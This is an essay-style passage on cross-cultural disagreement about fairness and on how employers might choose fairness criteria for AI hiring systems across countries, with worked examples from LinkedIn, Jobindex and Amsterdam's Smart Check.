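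Ronald Dworkin reviewed Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. He quoted Walzer's claim that careers "in our culture" are supposed to be open to talents, so a quota system violates candidates' rights. Dworkin objected that Americans disagree about this, so a theory that bases justice on shared understandings can't settle whether quotas are just. He added that justice must be "our critic not our mirror", because people use it to criticize their traditions.

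In a letter to The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer replied that people can disagree within a tradition. He wrote that both sides of the American dispute about quotas accept that jobs have some connection with talent and performance, but disagree about what this implies. He compared a social critic to a judge who works out the principles behind a body of law. Dworkin answered that several principles usually fit the record about equally well. To choose the best one, he argued, a judge or critic has to ask which is most just, a question the tradition cannot settle.

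Dworkin also reported that, on Walzer's theory, a caste system is just in a society whose traditions accept it. Walzer called this a "very partial account" of his view but put off discussing the issue. In the example, if people believe that birth should determine who gets every good, hiring all 200 people from A does not violate the meaning of a job in their society. Dworkin suspected Walzer of assuming that any society with a civil service must fill its posts by merit. That assumption would give the excluded applicants an argument, but Walzer denied that goods have such fixed meanings.

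The dissenters help Walzer more than any such rule does. He wrote that when understandings are controversial, a just society must provide ways to express and settle the disagreement, so it could not just silence dissenters. Reiner reports that other critics of Walzer argue that shared understandings often result from domination and so have no moral force. Reiner replies that meanings are always open to dispute, and that a society's critics can use the gap between its practices and its deeper principles. For example, a dissenter might appeal to a religious teaching that everyone has equal worth.

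Reiner thinks people can always read a tradition in an egalitarian way. Perhaps they can, but others can presumably read the same tradition in a hierarchical way, so we still have to answer Dworkin's question about how to choose between the two readings. Real dissenters also borrow ideas from abroad, as Ambedkar did from John Dewey, and it would be strange to discount part of his case against untouchability because it drew on an American philosopher.

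### Human rights as a common minimum

Universalists try to give the dissenters a standard that doesn't depend on their neighbours' views. Rachels and Rachels suggest asking whether a practice helps or harms the people it affects, since every culture values human happiness. They also argue that some rules, such as those against murder and lying, exist everywhere because no society could survive without them. The second argument doesn't help people in B, because caste societies have survived for centuries.

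Human rights address exclusion more directly. Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the declaration's rights regardless of characteristics such as race, sex, religion, social origin or birth. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) defends these rights as a minimum that many cultures can accept. It notes that the declaration's drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and cites research that found some support for such rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The paper acknowledges that Western governments have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but replies that opponents of colonial rule and of authoritarian governments have used them too.

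A rule that bars people from jobs because of their birth plainly conflicts with this minimum. But universalists who hold that disagreement between cultures does not disprove a moral claim cannot consistently treat agreement as proof of one. Governments may also sign declarations that many of their citizens would reject. The case for a right against discrimination therefore has to rest on the interests that the right protects. Wide agreement makes the right easier to apply and is evidence against the claim that only Westerners believe in it.

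The minimum leaves most of the dispute about hiring open, because supporters of 170/30 and of 120/80 both claim to be opposing discrimination.

### Three children and a flute

Some of this conflict would remain even if everyone shared a culture. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla spent months making it. An egalitarian would probably give it to Bob and a libertarian to Carla. A utilitarian, who wants the most happiness overall, might favour Anne, but would also have to consider Bob's poverty and how the decision would affect people's willingness to make things.

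Each child has an argument that an impartial person could accept. Sen therefore doubts that reasoning will always identify one perfectly just arrangement. His position is pluralist but not relativist, because the three claims would have some force in any country. The same kinds of claim appear in hiring, where one applicant would do the job best, another needs it most and a third has worked hardest to prepare for it.

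Sen argues that people can often agree that one option is more just than another without agreeing on the best one. Someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí doesn't need to know whether the Mona Lisa is the greatest painting in the world. In the caste society, hiring 170 and 30 instead of 200 and 0 looks better from several points of view:

| | 200 from A, none from B | 170 from A, 30 from B |
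|---|---|---|
| Are the 200 best scorers hired? | No | Yes |
| Share of qualified applicants hired (A/B) | 66.7% / 0% | 56.7% / 30% |
| Share of all applicants hired (A/B) | 33.3% / 0% | 28.3% / 7.5% |

A meritocrat prefers the second result because better scorers get the jobs. Supporters of equal opportunity and demographic parity prefer it because the gaps that concern them are smaller, though neither group would be satisfied. All three can oppose the exclusion while still arguing about 150/50 and 120/80. A strict libertarian might not join them, since he would let a private employer hire whomever it likes, but he would object if the society kept B out by force.

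Sen wants people to compare such claims through public reasoning, meaning open discussion in which they must answer one another's arguments. He would include the views of outsiders, because a whole community can share a prejudice. Public reasoning also helps the dissenters, because their argument counts however few they are. But Sen accepts that reasonable people may still disagree at the end.

### Disagreement about facts and about principles

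Many apparent moral disagreements depend on different beliefs about the world. Rachels and Rachels imagine a society that refuses to eat cows because its members think a cow might contain their grandmother's soul. Its members and their critics agree that it would be wrong to eat a grandmother, and disagree only about whether her soul could be in a cow. Similarly, some defenders of caste have held that people are born into a low caste because of what they did in earlier lives. Someone who believes this might exclude low-caste people while accepting the principle that everyone should get what they deserve.

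Harman's test for genuine moral conflict excludes cases like these, because two opposed judgments can both be correct only if neither depends on a factual mistake or bad reasoning. *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) describes the relativist's reply that some disputes would pass this test, such as those over eating animals or sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred.

A hypothetical example shows how much the facts could matter in hiring. Suppose 50% of a country's people are meritocrats, 30% are egalitarians and 20% are libertarians, and an employer hires 170 people from A and 30 from B. The libertarians accept the result and the egalitarians reject it, whatever produced the scores. The meritocrats accept it only if they think the scores reflect ability and effort. If 60% of them think so, half the country accepts the result (20% + 30%). Conclusive evidence that the scores reflect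 ability and effort would raise acceptance to 70%, and conclusive evidence that they don't would lower it to 20%. In a country with 20% meritocrats and 60% libertarians, acceptance would stay between 60% and 80% whatever the evidence showed.

The 60-country experiment suggests that people disagree substantially about principle. Norwegian and Chinese participants treated luck very differently even though they all knew what had caused the inequality, and reluctance to interfere probably explains only part of the gap. In real hiring disputes, people also disagree about what causes unequal scores, so evidence could narrow their differences. But evidence cannot settle which of those causes an applicant should be held responsible for.

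### What this means for AI

Prabhakaran and colleagues, who worked at Google, DeepMind and two other AI organizations, want developers to start from human rights. They argue that research on fair AI has relied heavily on US law and largely neglected religion and language, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers both. Among 138 papers and abstracts from a leading fairness conference in 2019 and 2020, they found only one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship.

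Their approach also gives developers a reason to look beyond national law, which may leave a group unprotected. If a vendor sold a hiring model to the employer in the caste society and the model rejected everyone from B, local custom would not excuse the vendor. The UN's guiding principles of 2011 make companies responsible for identifying and preventing harm to people's rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues would have a developer ask who could be harmed, which of their rights are at risk, and whether a remedy would threaten anyone else's. They describe respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, and do not derive a fairness criterion from it.

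*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) is more relativist. It describes fairness as a cultural construct whose interpretations sometimes cannot be reconciled, and argues that current tests measure agreement with Western ideals. The criticism of the tests is well supported, since an auditor who uses American racial categories in India will miss caste. But someone who thinks discrimination is wrong everywhere can also say that this auditor examined the wrong groups. The paper also objects to "data colonialism", an objection that is hard to make without a moral standard that applies to both the companies responsible and the people harmed.

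Critics also argue that the technology industry's habit of reducing fairness to a formula is itself Western, and fits poorly with traditions such as Confucian ethics, which place more weight on virtue. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, since imperial China ranked candidates for office by examination. Still, people may well judge a decision as much by how an institution treats them as by its hiring rates. Even those who think fairness varies greatly between cultures often expect people to want some of the same things from an institution that uses AI: openness about how it decides, someone who answers for its mistakes, and a way to contest the result. All three would be useful to a dissenter from B, even in a country where most people thought her exclusion was fair.

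## How can a criterion be chosen for a system used in several countries?

An employer that hires in several countries can choose a fairness criterion without first deciding which theory of justice is right, but the law seldom specifies which criterion to use. The EU's AI Act requires companies to look for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), this leaves the criterion to the companies that build the systems, to technical standards and to the interpretation of discrimination law. New York City requires a comparison of selection rates for hiring software, but *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that a system can pass such an audit and still discriminate in other ways. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that a European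 court may find a system discriminatory even if it satisfies a fairness metric, or may accept a disadvantage that the employer can justify.

### Six decisions in order

The employer can work through six decisions, each of which narrows the next:

1. Name the decision and the good at stake.
2. Find out what each country's law requires, permits and forbids.
3. Identify the groups that matter in each country, and check whether anyone can measure them lawfully and accurately.
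4. Decide what counts as merit for this job.
5. Choose the criterion and the result that counts as failing it.
6. Record who may change the criterion, and when.

A place on a shortlist and a job are different goods, and an employer can be more generous with interviews than with posts.

The legal review comes early because it removes options, and it has to cover each characteristic separately. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) lists veteran status and genetic information among the characteristics that US law protects, and marital status among those that New Zealand law protects. Some groups matter locally but appear in no statute, and employers are not allowed to record who belongs to some of the groups that the law protects. If an employer has no usable data on a group, it can't use a criterion that compares groups and has to rely on other checks, such as asking whether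 each requirement is necessary for the job.

*I think this is fair* (2025) reports that experts tend to apply one metric to every protected characteristic, often in different settings, and that improving a metric for one characteristic can worsen it for another. An employer might sensibly use equal opportunity for men and women, because it has years of sales records for both, but compare only hiring rates for a caste group that it has rarely hired.

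The decision about merit can remove some of the conflict. In the running example, if the scores only separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones, the employer has no reason to rank the 400 who qualify, and it could draw lots among them without recording anyone's group.

Choosing a criterion also means choosing a calculation. Suppose an employer hires 2% of applicants from one group and 1% from another. The gap is one percentage point, but the second group's rate is half the first's. The rejection rates, 98% and 99%, look almost equal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that one such calculation can miss possible discrimination that another would detect. An employer that chooses the calculation before seeing any results can't pick the one that makes its hiring look fairest.

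Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the rule. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian organizations, recommends consulting the people affected, taking legal advice, recording the reasons for the choice and reporting results on several criteria. Many hiring systems combine parts from several suppliers, so *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* also asks suppliers to disclose which definition of fairness their tools follow. The record should state what triggers a review, such as a new law, a retrained model or a fall in applications from one group. As Giannopoulos and colleagues point out, a system that keeps rejecting women may discourage other women from applying, which would change the rates the employer compares.

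Few teams seem to work this systematically. The interview study *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) found that practitioners on several continents used similar technical methods, but that structured approaches were less common.

### Four ways to build the system

| Design | Main benefit | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion everywhere | Easy to explain and audit | May break local law or miss local groups |
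| The strictest common rule | One policy satisfies every country | May not exist |
| Separate settings for each country | Fits local law and groups | Hard to audit and easy to manipulate |
| A common prediction model with local selection policies | Keeps predictions apart from policy | Spreads the model's errors to every country |

A company that uses one criterion everywhere usually takes it from the country where its developers work. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) warns that models designed to comply with US law may breach British law. But using a single criterion also benefits applicants, because a company that promises everyone the same rule can't quietly adopt a weaker one where regulators are less active.

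The strictest common rule sounds safer, but laws can be strict in opposite directions. US law is strict about racial preference, while South African law is strict about employers that do nothing to change an unrepresentative workforce. Let L(c) be the set of hiring procedures that are lawful in country c. A common rule has to belong to all of these sets at once:

L(1) ∩ L(2) ∩ … ∩ L(n)

If one country requires a procedure that another forbids, no single procedure can satisfy both. A company that operates in both South Africa and the United States could adopt one rule, "follow local law on preferences", but that amounts to a separate setting for each country. Companies can still use the same rules across countries for other matters, such as giving reasons for rejections and dropping requirements that have little to do with the job.

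Separate settings for each country resolve the legal conflict but create administrative problems. The company has to decide which settings apply to someone in Lyon who applies for a remote job based in Chicago. A local manager whose system fails a test may change the setting instead of fixing the system, and a small country may have too few hires to show whether its setting works.

In the fourth design, one model estimates how well each applicant would do the job, and a separate policy in each country turns these scores into decisions. An Indian ministry can reserve posts while an American employer uses the same kind of score without regard to race. Auditors can check whether the scores mean the same thing in every group, and lawyers can examine the selection policy without having to understand the model.

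This design seems the best of the four for most employers, although that judgment is based on reasoning rather than on trials that compare the designs. The design also depends on predictions that are accurate in every country. A model trained mainly on American files may misjudge Indian women who share phones, and a reservation will not correct its ranking within each group. The employer therefore has to test the common model in each country and replace it where it fails. Predicted sales can also mean different things in a rich city and a poor region, so what the model predicts may have to vary by place too.

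### The 200 jobs in four countries

Suppose group B is a racial minority in the United States, women in France, the "other backward classes" in India, and Black and brown people in Brazil. Suppose also that the employer reaches every result except 170/30 by preferring applicants from B. In the table, "could sue" means that a group's rejected members would have an arguable claim, though they might lose.

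| Outcome (A/B) | Private firm in the US or France | Indian central ministry | Brazilian federal ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170/30, score order | B could sue | Too few from B | Too few from B |
| 150/50, equal opportunity | Either group could sue | Too few from B | Too few from B |
| 146/54, guaranteed minimum | Either group could sue | Too few from B | Too few from B |
| 126/74, over and above | A could sue | Required | Possible result of the quota |
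| 120/80, demographic parity | A could sue | More than the quota gives | Possible result of the quota |
| 100/100, quantitative parity | A could sue | More than the quota gives | More than the quota gives |

The American employer has no risk-free option. If it hires 170 and 30, it may have to defend its scores against a disparate-impact claim. If it uses race to reach 150/50 or 146/54, it still fails the four-fifths test and also gives rejected applicants from A a claim of direct discrimination. Using race to reach 126/74 or 120/80 passes the test, but those applicants still have a claim. The method matters more than the numbers, because a lottery among all qualified applicants would also produce about 150/50, but no applicant could say that the employer had treated them differently because of their race. Public employers are subject to the same statute and also to strict scrutiny under the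 Constitution.

In France, women could challenge the 170/30 result as indirect discrimination, and the employer would have to justify its ranking. The tie-break that EU law allows might move a few jobs near the cut-off, but hardly the 20 needed for equal opportunity. If B were an ethnic minority, the employer could not ordinarily record who belonged to it, so it could not calculate most of these results. French public employers face similar limits.

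An Indian central ministry must reach the 126/74 result if B is the only listed group among the applicants, because the 27% reservation is added to the places B wins in open competition. Private employers have no such duty. The law would probably not stop a private firm from hiring 170 and 30, and the firm could also choose to hire more people from B.

Brazil's 30% quota for federal jobs would reserve 60 of the 200. If people from B who win open posts don't count towards the quota, the best 140 applicants fill the open posts. Between 14 and 20 of them come from B, because the best 146 include 20, so B gets between 74 and 80 jobs. If those winners do count, B is guaranteed only 60. The quota does not bind private firms, but the ban on indirect racial discrimination does, so a 170/30 split could still be challenged. A voluntary preference is probably easier to defend in Brazil than in the United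 States, although the Brazilian Supreme Court's approval of racial quotas concerned a university, not private hiring.

A private employer in all four countries could therefore use one model with different selection policies. In the United States it would rank by score if the scores predict differences in performance, and otherwise draw lots among the qualified. In France it could add a tie-break for women, and in India and Brazil a voluntary reservation. A vendor that also sells to governments would have to supply software that allows preferences by caste in India but not by race in the United States.

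### How LinkedIn divides the problem

LinkedIn has published more about its choices than most recruitment companies. Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products* (2018) reported that its search results for recruiters would begin to reflect the gender balance of the underlying talent pool. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, describe the method that LinkedIn published in 2019. Let p be a group's share of the candidates that a search retrieves. At every position k in the ranking:

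p × k, rounded down ≤ members of the group in the first k places ≤ p × k, rounded up

If women make up 40% of the candidates, the first ten places must include exactly four women. The program fills each place with the highest-scoring candidate from whichever group is furthest behind its share, so it never compares a man's score with a woman's.

The effect of this rule depends on who is in the pool. If a search in the running example returned all 1,000 applicants and the recruiter hired the first 200, the hires would be split 120/80, which satisfies demographic parity. If the search returned only the 400 qualified applicants, B's share of the pool would fall to 25% and the split would be 150/50, which satisfies equal opportunity. A search filter can therefore move 30 jobs from B to A, even if nobody regards it as a fairness rule.

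LinkedIn's broader 2023 framework separates "equal AI treatment" from "product equity". According to Behzad and colleagues, the company pursues equal treatment by testing its models with metrics such as predictive parity, looking for the causes of any gaps and using demographic data cautiously. Product equity covers features with wider goals. One is the "diversity nudge", which alerts recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results and suggests different search filters. Thier (2022) reported its launch in *Corporate America is still too male*.

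The framework resembles a shared prediction model with a separate policy, except that it distinguishes between two aims rather than between countries. It usefully makes the equity decision visible, but leaves that decision to recruiters, who can ignore the nudge. The 2019 ranking rule is harder to classify because it uses gender to rank people, whatever purpose the company gives.

LinkedIn reported in 2019 that its method raised the worst-represented group in the first 100 search results from about 77% of its expected share to about 99%. Starting in December 2024, Behzad and colleagues audited the results from outside the company, collecting data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches made in New York State. They found women under-represented in the first 25 results of nearly every search for which they could retrieve the full list. The gap had almost disappeared by the 75th result,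 but recruiters may never look that far.

A program that followed the published rule exactly would never leave a group a whole person short of its target at any position in the ranking. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, or its data may differ from the auditors', who inferred gender mainly from first names and used a cheaper version of the product that hides some candidates. The auditors never saw a diversity nudge. They also tested only the US version, so their results do not show how LinkedIn ranks people elsewhere. LinkedIn has trouble measuring race even in the US, where only about 6% of its members have reported theirs. It estimates the rest partly from surnames and locations, a method that would work badly in India.

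Detailed accounts from other companies are rare. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, describe how Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal, tried to define fairness for software that suggests candidates to its recruiters. They interviewed 40 people about their experiences of unfairness and asked them to help design measures. The account covers one country, but the method could work in others. In a survey of 246 job seekers, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment, and they most often suspected age as the cause. A company that copied LinkedIn's focus on gender would have missed this. However, only nine of the 40 interviewees were job seekers, while 26 worked for Jobindex.

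### Asking the people affected

Amsterdam consulted the people affected by an algorithm more thoroughly than most institutions do, but then overruled them. The city wanted a program called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications officials should investigate, and it faced the same choice among criteria that arises in hiring. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the text of a joint investigation by three news organizations, reports that officials chose to spread wrongful investigations equally across groups, which meant aiming for equal false positive rates.

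In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council objected to the use of age and other variables, and the developers removed them. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop altogether, but officials continued. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the intrusion into everyone's data was disproportionate.

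The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers gave some past cases more weight and others less, which removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in testing. In a live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The journalists, who obtained the data, found that it also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. The city's more favourable account, on openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both accounts agree that the responsible alderman stopped the project in November 2023 because he could not rule out discrimination.

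The council's members had real influence over the variables, but officials kept the larger decisions of which criterion to use and whether to use an algorithm at all. No choice among fairness metrics could have expressed the council's main objection. Such consultation works better if participants can reject the system as well as adjust it. A right to appeal may not be an adequate substitute. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, an article on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome their rejection of the technology. Stopping Smart Check did not end the unfairness, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

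People without technical training can help choose the criterion. *EARN Fairness* (2024) tested a procedure in which 18 people who knew nothing about AI chose fairness metrics for a model that rated credit applicants. Each person first explored eight metrics using charts and individual cases, then ranked three favourites and said how large a gap they would tolerate. The researchers deliberately put people with different preferences into the same teams and asked each team to agree unanimously on a metric, with a voting method in reserve. The participants had no stake in the model, so agreement was probably easier than it would be among 1,000 people competing for 200 jobs.

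### When the majority chooses a harmful rule

A vote among those 1,000 applicants could favour the larger group. If all 600 members of A preferred hiring by score and all 400 members of B preferred demographic parity, hiring by score would win and B would get 30 jobs instead of 80. Real groups are less united, but the danger is greatest in the societies where a minority most needs protection. Surveys can hide this problem. Sasaki and colleagues found that the relationship between ethnicity and people's choice of criterion differed between countries, so a national average may be a poor guide to what a minority wants.

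Averaging people's views instead of counting votes does not solve this. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to describe each person's moral priorities as a list of weights, average the lists and let the average settle every dispute. In their simplest model, everyone in a group has the same priorities. Let α be the minority's share of the population and φ the angle between the two groups' lists of weights, where 0° means identical priorities and 180° means opposite ones. The average lies at an angle ψ from the majority's list, given by:

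tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The more the groups disagree (the larger φ is), the worse the method serves minorities. The minority, B, wins a share ψ/φ of the disputes. If B is 40% of the population, it wins about 37% of them when φ is 90° and about 26% when φ is 150°. If B is 10% of the population, those shares fall to 7% and 2%.

The result is worse if people exaggerate their preferences. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that pull the average back to its view. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two sides reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Picking a person at random and following her preferences would give each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, and nobody would have a reason to lie. That might be tolerable for thousands of small decisions, but few people would accept it for one hiring rule that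 decides all 200 jobs. Feffer and colleagues want institutions to give disadvantaged groups an effective voice and support deliberation, rather than rely on a formula for combining votes.

To limit the danger, an employer should first reject any rule that would violate its legal duties or the basic right not to be excluded because of birth, so that no vote can produce the 200/0 result. Participants can then choose among the remaining rules after seeing how many jobs each would give each group.

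The employer could also require separate majorities in A and B before it changes the rule. That would stop A from imposing a worse rule on B but also let A block a better one, so the rule that applies when the groups can't agree matters a lot. If that rule is hiring by score, A can keep 170 of the jobs by refusing every proposal. A starting rule that lasts only a year or two would give both groups a reason to negotiate, if neither knew which rule an independent body would choose if they failed to agree.
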